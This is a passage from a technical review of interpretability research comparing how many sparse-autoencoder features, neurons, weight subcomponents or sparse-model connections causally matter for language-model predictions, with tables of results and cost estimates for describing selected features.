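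If a component is a backup that switches on, its response should stay flat until the main signal is weak enough and then rise, while a counterweight's response should follow a straight line. The measurements fitted a line well, and lines based on three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. That ratio may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose output vectors pointed towards words for truth or falsity.

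They also tested the IOI heads of GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could influence followed the rule, all as counterweights. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of backups as dormant, meaning unused in the intact model, because a counterweight already suppresses the answer there.

### Features trained to rebuild activity

The usual training objective for SAEs and transcoders doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. In the earlier example of the residual stream (3, 2, 9), feature A adds 9 to a number that the rest of the model doesn't use, and feature B adds 1 to the number that determines whether the model answers "Mary" or "John". Leaving A out of the reconstruction raises the squared error by 81, while leaving B out raises it by 1. Training therefore strongly favors reconstructing A, although only B affects the answer.

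Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a real model. The 16 features most aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the size of the residual stream, compared with 5.7% for the 16 that ranked high on both measures. Yet removing the first group changed only about half as many answers as removing the second.

A high gradient wasn't enough either. The 16 features with the highest gradients changed only 5.4% of answers, perhaps because some of them were barely active. Another set of 16, chosen by how much each feature added to the probe's reading when its activation was taken into account, changed 17.6%, almost as many as the whole direction did. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

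Features come closest to being unused when they reconstruct activity that no part of the model uses. But a test on one prompt can't show that a feature is unused, because the model may use the same information on another prompt.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied the opposite mismatch, features that point in the right direction but never become active. Bal used a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers and represents 22 of the features well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction and checked whether it became active when the artificial feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never did, compared with two in a good SAE.

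Only one of those 17 matches seems to have met Bal's standard for a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of the computation, 18 matches in the poor SAE met the standard, and three of them never became active. The good SAE again had two failures.

Both failures in the good SAE had the same cause. The toy network had stored two artificial features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for the line. Since SAE activations can't be negative, the SAE feature could respond to only one of the two. When Bal forced its activation negative, the output for the other artificial feature rose strongly, in one case by 310 times the average change in the remaining outputs.

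Bal uses the term "causally inert" for SAE features that are never active, even though their directions can affect the output. Because these features are inactive, they don't count towards the causal sparsity gap. In a small check on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, which used a looser standard of similarity, one of the seven matching features was inactive.

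## Does the gap belong to the model or to the dictionary of features?

Both the model and the dictionary contribute to the gap. A small share of components accounts for most of a behavior even when researchers count the model's own neurons instead of learned features, so dictionaries don't create the gap. But its size changes with the dictionary, the units that researchers count, and the test that a small set of components has to pass. In one small language model, 6 components matter for a single prediction by one test and 150 by a stricter one.

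### Wider dictionaries for the same layer

A simple experiment is to keep the model fixed and change the dictionary. Sarkar and Deka did this in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, using seven public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The widest has 64 times as many features as the narrowest, but all seven have about the same average number of features active at each token (L0).

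They ran the SAEs on 200 general prompts and counted the features that fired and the features that were causally active. A feature "fires" if it is active on more than one token in 10,000. It is causally active if its attribution score, averaged over the text, exceeds a threshold. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of firing features grew 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causally active features grew only 4.35 times.

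| Features in the SAE | Causally active | Share of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.00% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the narrowest SAE would pass, which fixed the first row in advance. They then applied the same threshold to the other six SAEs, so only those six counts are findings.

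Part of the slow growth may come from averaging. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens and has an effect of 1 whenever it is active, so its average score is 0.01. A wider SAE might replace it with ten narrower features, each active on 0.1% of tokens with the same effect, so each has an average score of 0.001. With a threshold of 0.005, the count falls from one to zero, but on any prompt where the original feature mattered, one of its replacements matters just as much. A falling share of causally active features therefore doesn't imply that fewer features matter on a single prompt. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this kind of splitting caused the dip at 65,536 features, but they had not saved the data needed to test this directly.

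The factor of 4.35 also depends heavily on the threshold. Growth was 3.1-fold at three times the original threshold and 4.4-fold at ten times. It was 12.3-fold at three-tenths of the original and 21.4-fold at one-tenth, faster than the growth in firing features. The result failed Sarkar and Deka's preregistered robustness test, which required growth below tenfold at four of the five thresholds. An appendix reports growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at three-tenths.

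The choice of SAEs matters even more. In the standard set for the same layer, L0 (the average number of features active per token) varies with width, and the causally active count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801, which is more than the increase in width. Sarkar and Deka regard this as a distortion, because a higher L0 raises the scores. They also found that the count grew only 1.3 to 1.6 times in three SAE designs when the width grew 16-fold.

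Their comparison across models is weaker evidence. Of the features that fired, 97.95% were not causally active in Gemma-2-2B, 97.86% in Llama-3.1-8B and 95.23% in Pythia-410M. But they reset the threshold to the top 2% for each model, so these figures depend only on how many of the SAE's features fire.

### A random encoder

Sarkar and Deka also replaced the encoder or decoder vectors of the narrowest SAE and counted again with the same threshold.

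| Version of the SAE | Causally active features |
|---|---|
| Trained encoder and decoder | 328 |
| Trained encoder, random decoder | 225 |
| Trained encoder, decoder vectors shuffled among features | 170 |
| Random encoder, trained decoder | 3,040 |

With a random encoder, 9.27 times as many features passed the threshold, although the model and the decoder vectors hadn't changed. Nearly every feature now fired (16,367 of 16,384), and each added a vector in a direction that the model responds to. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the trained encoder works mainly as a filter that keeps features inactive. The low count in the trained SAE is therefore partly due to training it to use few features at a time.

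The figure of 3,040 is not a better estimate. A random encoder gives no useful description of the model's activity, so its features are "important" only in the sense that changing them would disturb the output. But the experiment shows that the score can't identify the directions the model itself uses. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, SAEs of eight widths recovered none of them in any of 24 runs.

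### Few features per prompt, many dimensions across text

The number of features depends on the dictionary, but the number of dimensions in the residual stream does not. Sarkar and Deka therefore define a quantity that needs no dictionary, the causal dimensionality of a layer. It starts from a table J of the rates at which each logit changes with each number in the residual stream. Multiplying J by its own transpose and averaging over many inputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the logits respond along each independent direction. If *p* stands for each eigenvalue's share of the total, then

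causal dimensionality = exp(−Σ *p* × ln *p*)

In the earlier example with three numbers, the first number sets the logit of "Mary", the second sets that of "John", and nothing uses the third. The shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the causal dimensionality is exp(ln 2) = 2. If the logit of "Mary" were three times the first number, the shares would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the causal dimensionality would be about 1.4.

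Computing this for Gemma-2-2B would take 2,304 backward passes per input, one for each dimension. Sarkar and Deka estimated it from the SAE counts instead, by fitting a curve that levels off:

causally active features = κ × (1 − exp(−width / τ))

Here κ is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. The fitted ceiling was about 1,990, or 86% of the 2,304 dimensions.

The estimate is very uncertain. The curve has two free parameters and is fitted to only the four widest SAEs. One 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130, though the true value can't exceed 2,304. The count also shows little sign of levelling off, since the last doubling of width raised it from 763 to 1,427. At the narrowest width, which the fit left out, the curve predicts 37 causally active features, but the measured count is 328.

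Features can outnumber the dimensions they span, because several can write in nearly the same direction. A second measure, the square of the summed scores divided by the sum of their squares, came to about 280. (It would equal 280 if 280 features had equal nonzero scores and the rest scored zero.) Sarkar and Deka treat 1,990 as correct only to an order of magnitude.

Even if the model uses most of its dimensions across prompts, the gap on any one prompt can still be large. If each prompt depended on 20 dimensions and no two prompts shared any, 116 prompts would be enough to cover all 2,304.

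A test on verb agreement supports this. Sarkar and Deka checked whether their scoring method would find the 56 features that Marks and colleagues had identified in one layer of Pythia-70M. On sentences from the agreement task, the top 1% of features by score included 24 of the 56, the top 2% included 43 and the top 5% included 55. With scores from general text, the method found only 4% of the 56, so features that matter a great deal for one task can score very low when averaged over many.

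### Circuits made of neurons

If a circuit of neurons is small, a learned dictionary can't be the reason, because neurons are part of the model itself. Earlier comparisons suggested that such circuits would be very large. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed roughly 50,000 neurons to account for half of the performance on verb agreement.

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these studies were wrong to treat the entries of an MLP's final output as neurons. They counted the neurons in the MLP's wider inner row instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the non-linear function, which acts on each inner neuron separately and so makes the model more likely to use single neurons as units, whereas nothing singles out the individual entries of the output.

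They used the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues, but with Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average values, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs.

They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which tests for important neurons that the circuit has missed. They call the result completeness:

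Completeness = (L(M without C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

The symbols are the same as in the faithfulness formula. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0 because nothing outside it can do the task.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, and the difference from SAEs on the MLPs disappeared. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include reconstruction errors as nodes. Neurons still gave sparser circuits than MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues scored them without paired prompts, and also when they set the removed neurons to zero.

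Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Their non-linear function, SiLU, gives exactly zero only when its input is zero, so almost all of them are nonzero at any time. If every nonzero neuron counts as active, active neurons outnumber the 200 important ones by more than 2,000 to 1 at a single position. That is far larger than any ratio reported for features, but it mainly reflects how rarely neurons are zero. The 200 neurons also account for just one contrast, singular versus plural, because mean ablation leaves in place whatever the test sentences have in common.

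Results for two Gemma-2 models were similar. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size. Dictionary width may therefore affect the size of a task circuit less than it affects the counts from general text.

Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest answers, which left 257. They picked out by hand 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron was enough to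 make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Sparsity can therefore be found without learned features, at least on these tasks, though such features may still help in understanding it. One neuron in the agreement circuit, for example, has negative activations on plural English subjects such as "they" and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections, with about 100,000 needed among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for a faithfulness above 80%. They also removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case studies, because these neurons appeared in every task at many positions and seemed to carry nothing task-specific.

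Engineers trying to make models faster had already found that a given input needs only some of a model's neurons. In *Deja Vu* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues called this contextual sparsity. They trained small networks to predict which attention heads and neurons each input would need, and skipped the rest. On average, they could skip about 85% in OPT models, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, ran more than twice as fast. OPT's activation function sets negative values to zero, so many of its neurons are inactive. Most newer models use functions like SiLU, which rarely output exactly zero. For these models, a 2024 method called TEAL sets the smallest 40% to 50% of activations to zero with little loss of quality.

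These shares are much less extreme than 200 neurons out of 458,752. A faster model has to preserve its predictions on all kinds of text, while a circuit for verb agreement has to preserve only one preference.

### Components of the weights

Whereas SAEs and transcoders break down a model's activity, parameter decomposition breaks down its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and covers attention as well as the MLPs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They expressed each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the incoming activity and writes one direction in the outgoing activity.

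A second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay. Training repeats three steps:

1. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 may keep anything from 30% to 100% of its strength.
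2. Choose these numbers in two ways, once at random and once by searching for the combination that most damages the output.
3. Adjust the subcomponents and their importances so that the KL divergence from the original output stays low and the importances are as small as possible.

The search for damaging combinations is the main addition to an earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which used only random ones. That method had replaced gradient-based scores with learned importances because gradients are often a poor guide to what a component does. The network that predicts these importances also needs to take context into account. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out, a separate small network for each subcomponent, without access to the other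 tokens, has to give both occurrences the same importance.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at a given token. Using only those raised the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. As with the 100 occurrences of Chen and colleagues, the small set reproduces the model only roughly.

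Like a feature, a subcomponent can be active without being causally important, for example because later layers suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect active subcomponents to outnumber causally important ones.

To study single predictions, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched twice for the smallest set that predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The first search only required the set to work when everything else was removed, and it found a set of 6 subcomponents. The second also required the set to work under random and damaging combinations of partial removals, and it found a set of 150.

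| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 kept | Probability of "her", 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts removed | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The 6 subcomponents form two understandable routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. Together they predict the next word better than the whole model does. This is a reason for caution, because removing everything else also removes the routes that support competing words. If some of those routes are restored without the parts that normally suppress them, the prediction fails.

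Both searches used the same model, subcomponents and prompt, so the 25-fold difference came entirely from the definition of "enough". Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research on small circuits, since most methods don't search for damaging combinations. Chen and colleagues also removed all other occurrences together, although their KL measure penalises a set that makes the right answer too likely.

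A second prompt shows that the weaker test can miss subcomponents that matter. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 of the original model lowers this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same ones from a circuit of 158 subcomponents, along with everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed close to 1. Under damaging combinations, it fell to 0.021.

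The stricter test doesn't give a final count either. The decomposition of the whole model had a KL divergence of 0.83 when the search for damage ran for 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every possible combination, so it's unclear how strict the test should be.

The low counts also come partly from training, which rewards small importances. When *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* was announced on the forum LessWrong, a commenter doubted that transformers are very sparse and worried that the method relies on components that matter for only a few tokens. A respondent pointed to two subcomponents that are important at almost every token because they direct attention to the previous token, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

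### Models trained with few connections

Researchers can also change the model. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

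They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote when it opened with a double one. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of neurons and other units that could reach a target loss, with all other units fixed at their averages. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections, which are the nonzero weights between the units it keeps.

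Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss on code. Removing a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on that circuit's task. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another identifies the kind of quote, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

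The two models had the same loss, so overall ability alone can't determine how many connections matter. That number also depends on how training arranged the computation, which makes it a property of the model. The factor of 16 compares the important parts of two models, one of which has far fewer connections in total, so it isn't a ratio of active to important parts.

Small circuits can also help predict a model's mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the full weight-sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

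The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained weight-sparse models alongside a dense model, with a translation between the two at each layer. Changing the "kind of quote" signal in the sparse model then made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the wrong quote.

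Starting from a trained dense model takes less compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each intermediate unit has few incoming and outgoing connections. For comparison, they split one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small in two other ways that reproduce it exactly but leave few zeros. Both needed more connections to retain the same performance on tasks that included IOI. Part of this difference is expected, because every unit in a dense split has thousands of connections. Still, the number of connections in a circuit depends on how researchers split the matrix, even when the matrix stays the same.

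Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in this way. The combined approximation errors resulted in a loss of 3.90, which further training of the remaining weights reduced to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed about 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On IOI and Doc-String, removing the circuits found in the model trained from the start barely reduced its performance or even improved it, while removing the converted model's circuits did reduce its performance. However, the converted model's circuits describe the retrained network, which may not compute its answers in quite the same way as the original GPT-2.

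## How is a limited budget of features chosen for a prompt?

Thousands of features are active on a prompt, and describing each one takes time or money. Researchers who want to explain an output therefore rank the active features by estimated causal contribution and describe only those near the top. Chen and colleagues keep a fixed budget of K feature occurrences per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues instead keep as many nodes of an attribution graph as needed to reach a fixed share of the total influence on the output.

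### What it costs to explain a feature

In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5.2 reads 40 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then tests the description. For each feature, the two steps use about 26,650 input tokens and 4,200 output tokens, mostly for the test, and cost an estimated $0.0235. The table shows this cost multiplied by the number of features in different sets.

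| Features to explain | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 occurrences kept on one prompt | at most $2.35 | at most $2.35 |
| Everything active on one prompt | $98 (4,188) | $122 (5,190) |
| Everything kept on 2,000 prompts | $103 (about 4,400) | $94 (about 4,000) |
| The whole dictionary | $12,321 (524,288) | $10,011 (425,984) |

The first row is a maximum because a feature kept at several tokens needs only one description. Reusing descriptions across prompts saves far more. Explaining every feature kept across all 2,000 Llama prompts would cost about five cents per prompt, and the total would be only slightly more than the cost of explaining every feature active on a single prompt.

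The 42-fold and 52-fold reductions per prompt are the active count divided by 100, so they are not evidence for the causal sparsity gap, although Chen and colleagues write that they mirror it. Keeping 100 occurrences at random would give the same reductions but preserve much less of the output, which is why the gap is a reason to rank features before describing them. The comparison with the whole dictionary also overstates the savings, since studying the IOI task doesn't require explaining features that never become active on it.

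Descriptions can be much cheaper. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, spent about $0.60 describing and grouping the roughly 585 features in a graph, or a tenth of a cent per feature. That price doesn't include testing each description. They gave GPT-5 mini five example passages per feature instead of 40. At that rate, describing all 4,188 active occurrences on a Llama prompt would cost a little over $4.

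The human attention a graph requires is harder to reduce. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. Human annotators of 15 published graphs grouped an average of only 34 features per graph. Even with a description of every active feature, someone who wanted to follow the computation would still have to leave most of them out.

### Keeping the top K

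The fixed-budget procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on a corrupted version, and compute the gradients with a backward pass.
2. Give every active feature occurrence a Feature Attribution Patching (FAP) score.
3. Rank the occurrences by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top K.
4. Run the replacement model with only those occurrences, and measure its KL divergence and faithfulness.
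5. Repeat this for every prompt, and combine the kept features into one list without duplicates.
6. Describe each feature on the list once, and test the description.

The three invented features from the earlier FAP example had scores of 0.6 (X), 0 (Y) and −0.8 (Z). A budget of two keeps Z and X, but a budget of one keeps only Z, which pushes the output away from the right answer. A very small budget can therefore keep features that oppose an answer and drop those that support it. GradSAE avoids this by keeping only features that support the answer, so its selection can't show which features opposed it.

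With budgets of up to 200 features, Chen and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to process 2,000 prompts, or 43 seconds per prompt. Patching the features one at a time took about 200 hours, or six minutes per prompt. The dollar figures above don't include this computing time.

### Features that matter in combination

FAP scores each occurrence separately, so it can discard a feature that matters only together with others. Chen and colleagues developed a variant, FAP-Synergy, that reconsiders the features near the cutoff. It divides the candidates into a core with clearly high scores and a boundary of marginal ones. For a boundary feature *b* and a core feature *c*, the synergy described earlier is

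synergy(*b*, *c*) = M(*b* and *c*) − M(*b*) − M(*c*)

where M is how much of the output measure the features recover, relative to a baseline. If *b* recovers 0.05 alone, *c* recovers 0.20 alone and the two recover 0.35 together, their synergy is 0.10.

Testing every possible pair would take too long, so FAP-Synergy samples eight core features as partners for each boundary feature:

1. Express the boundary feature's FAP score relative to the median score in the core.
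2. Measure its synergy with each of the eight partners, take the median, and divide it by the partners' median individual effect.
3. If the result is negative, replace it with zero, so that a feature doesn't lose its place for being redundant.
4. Multiply the result by 3, add it to the score from step 1, and use the totals to decide which boundary features fill the remaining places.

Suppose one place is left for either feature P, with a relative score of 0.4, or feature Q, with a relative score of 0.3. P has a negative median synergy, so its total stays at 0.4. Q has a median synergy of 0.02 with partners whose median effect is 0.2, which gives 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. Its total is 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so Q gets the last place, which would have gone to P under plain FAP.

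This is how Chen and colleagues recovered L0.2703, the Llama feature for tokens that start with "J", which had fallen just below the cutoff. But the method can't recover a feature that is essential to one partner and irrelevant to the other seven, because a single high value doesn't raise the median.

FAP-Synergy helps most at the smallest budget. On IOI with K = 50, it lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. Plain FAP needed K = 75 to reach 1.22 and 0.81. Chen and colleagues say this leaves 25 fewer feature occurrences to interpret, which reduces the work by about a third. That reduction is for a single prompt. Over many prompts, the amount of work depends on the number of distinct features, which they don't report for either budget.

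With 2,000 prompts, an improvement of about 0.1 is several times larger than sampling error would produce. The improvement shrinks to 0.01 at K = 100 and disappears at K = 200. When Chen and colleagues tuned the method at K = 100 on 500 separate prompts, the best of 30 settings lowered the KL divergence by only 0.001 from 1.14. The extra pair tests also take longer as the budget grows. At K = 800, FAP-Synergy took about 48 hours for 2,000 prompts and did no better than FAP.

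### Keeping a share of the influence

A fixed budget sets the number of features in advance but lets the fidelity vary from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues instead fix the share of total influence to keep, where a node's influence adds up all its routes to the output. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they reach a threshold, by default 80% of the total. They then prune the edges between the remaining nodes. They score each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges until these account for 98% of the total score.

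Suppose five features have influences of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. A threshold of 80% of the total keeps the first two. If each feature had an influence of 2, the same threshold would keep four. A threshold therefore keeps fewer features when influence is more concentrated, whereas a fixed budget of two would keep two in both cases.

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different thresholds on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG".

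| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here means the share of the inputs to the important nodes that comes from kept nodes rather than from pruned nodes or reconstruction errors. (The completeness of neuron circuits is a different measure.) The first nodes added raise completeness the most, with a gain of 0.12 from 27 to 55 nodes but only 0.04 from 137 to 236.

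With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and lowers completeness by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

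Keeping 80% of the influence doesn't necessarily preserve 80% of the behavior, partly because routes with opposing effects don't cancel in the influence scores. Completeness is also calculated from the graph, not by running the model with only the kept nodes, so a completeness of 0.70 isn't comparable with a faithfulness of 0.70.

Different measures of the same graph can also give different results. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reduced the graphs for five short prompts, using thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 and further filtering. Average completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through kept features, fell further, from 0.70 to 0.54.

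The same threshold can leave very different numbers of features. At 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes, while the graphs Patel and colleagues made for Gemma-2-2B have around 585 features. They used a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to represent a repeated step several times, and their model and prompts were also different. They had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get graphs of 40 to 80 features.

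Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the original values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence, which are also the defaults in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source Python package for making attribution graphs. The package also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default. At about 350 active features per token, the estimate for the Gemma CLT, a 22-token prompt would exceed that limit, so on longer prompts a fixed budget would apply before the influence threshold does.

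### How the methods compare as the budget grows

Chen and colleagues tested five ways of choosing features at budgets from 50 to 800. The table gives the KL divergence on IOI (lower is better), with Llama first and Gemma second in each cell.

| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 1.33 / 0.91 | 1.13 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
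| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 / 0.82 | 1.12 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 1.32 / 0.86 | 1.15 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 / 0.81 | 1.24 / 0.77 | 1.22 / 0.76 | 1.19 / 0.72 | 1.13 / 0.64 |
| Activation size | 1.59 / 1.29 | 1.52 / 1.25 | 1.32 / 1.18 | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.70 |

The first three methods give nearly identical results from K = 200 upwards. Chen and colleagues explain that a large budget includes most of the meaningful features under any reasonable ranking, so the order around the cutoff stops mattering. For budgets of 400 or more, they recommend plain FAP or RelP, which need less computation than FAP-Synergy.

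RelP and FAP need a larger K to converge in faithfulness. In Llama, RelP recovers 15% of the preference for the right name at K = 50, while FAP recovers 27%. They recover 37% and 43% at K = 200, and 57% and 58% at K = 400.

At K = 50, patching one feature at a time beats plain FAP in both models and slightly outperforms FAP-Synergy in Gemma, probably because it measures the strongest effects directly instead of estimating them. It hardly improves at larger K. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ranking becoming random once no features with an individual effect are left.

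That explanation can't account for the whole plateau, which begins earlier. About 255 features have a nonzero effect in isolation on an average Llama prompt, so the top 200 should all be among them. Yet going from 50 to 200 features lowers the KL divergence by only 0.04 with the single-feature ranking, compared with 0.48 with FAP. The added features may have very small effects, or they may work only alongside features that the ranking leaves out. Either way, a nonzero effect in isolation is a poor guide to which features work well as a set.

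Results on the Doc-String task show that comparing methods at a single budget can mislead. In Gemma, all five methods have a KL divergence between 0.40 and 0.43 at K = 50, but at K = 800, FAP reaches 0.12, while activation size and single-feature patching are both still at 0.36.

### Are the kept features easier to describe?

Pruning would bring a second benefit if the features that matter to a task were also easier to interpret, as Chen and colleagues expected. They scored the descriptions on three measures from an existing framework called FADE:

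- *Clarity*: GPT-5 mini sees only the description and writes texts that should activate the feature and texts that should not. The score is high if the feature responds mainly to the first kind.
- *Purity*: the score is high if the description separates real sentences that strongly activate the feature from those that don't.
- *Responsiveness*: the score is high if real sentences that fit the description reliably activate the feature.

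The table gives the average scores on Doc-String.

| Model and method | Budget | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FAP | 50 | 0.733 | 0.540 | 0.610 |
| Llama, FAP | 100 | 0.631 | 0.397 | 0.486 |
| Llama, FAP-Synergy | 50 | 0.765 | 0.581 | 0.652 |
| Llama, FAP-Synergy | 100 | 0.637 | 0.399 | 0.488 |
| Gemma, FAP | 50 | 0.770 | 0.644 | 0.722 |
| Gemma, FAP | 100 | 0.620 | 0.515 | 0.588 |
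| Gemma, FAP-Synergy | 50 | 0.774 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| Gemma, FAP-Synergy | 100 | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.591 |

Every score, including those for RelP and single-feature patching, is lower at K = 100. The declines are two to four times as large as the spread of about 0.04 to 0.05 that Chen and colleagues report for each average. The advantage of FAP-Synergy over FAP at K = 50 is smaller than that spread, so it is less certain.

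The averages also imply that the features added last have much worse descriptions. If doubling the budget doubled the number of distinct features, the features FAP added in Llama would have to average about 0.53 for clarity and about 0.25 for purity to lower the overall scores this much.

Features with higher causal scores therefore seem easier to describe, at least within the top 100. Chen and colleagues didn't score a random sample of active features, so it is still unknown whether high-scoring features are easier to describe than active features in general.

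Better feature selection doesn't guarantee better feature descriptions. On IOI at K = 50, FAP-Synergy had the highest clarity and purity in both models, but plain FAP had the lowest purity of the four methods. Chen and colleagues also point out that these measures score each feature separately. A set of features could score well even if its descriptions together failed to explain how the model reached its answer.

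### Choosing K

The sweep shows no natural stopping point, so the right budget depends on what the explanation is for. With FAP in Llama, successive doublings of the budget lower the KL divergence by 0.20, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.31. If the important features had run out, these reductions would shrink towards zero, but they are still large at K = 800. In Gemma the last reduction is smaller, at 0.15, down from 0.22, but still far from zero. The maximum cost of explaining one prompt also doubles each time, from $1.18 at K = 50 to $18.80 at K = 800.

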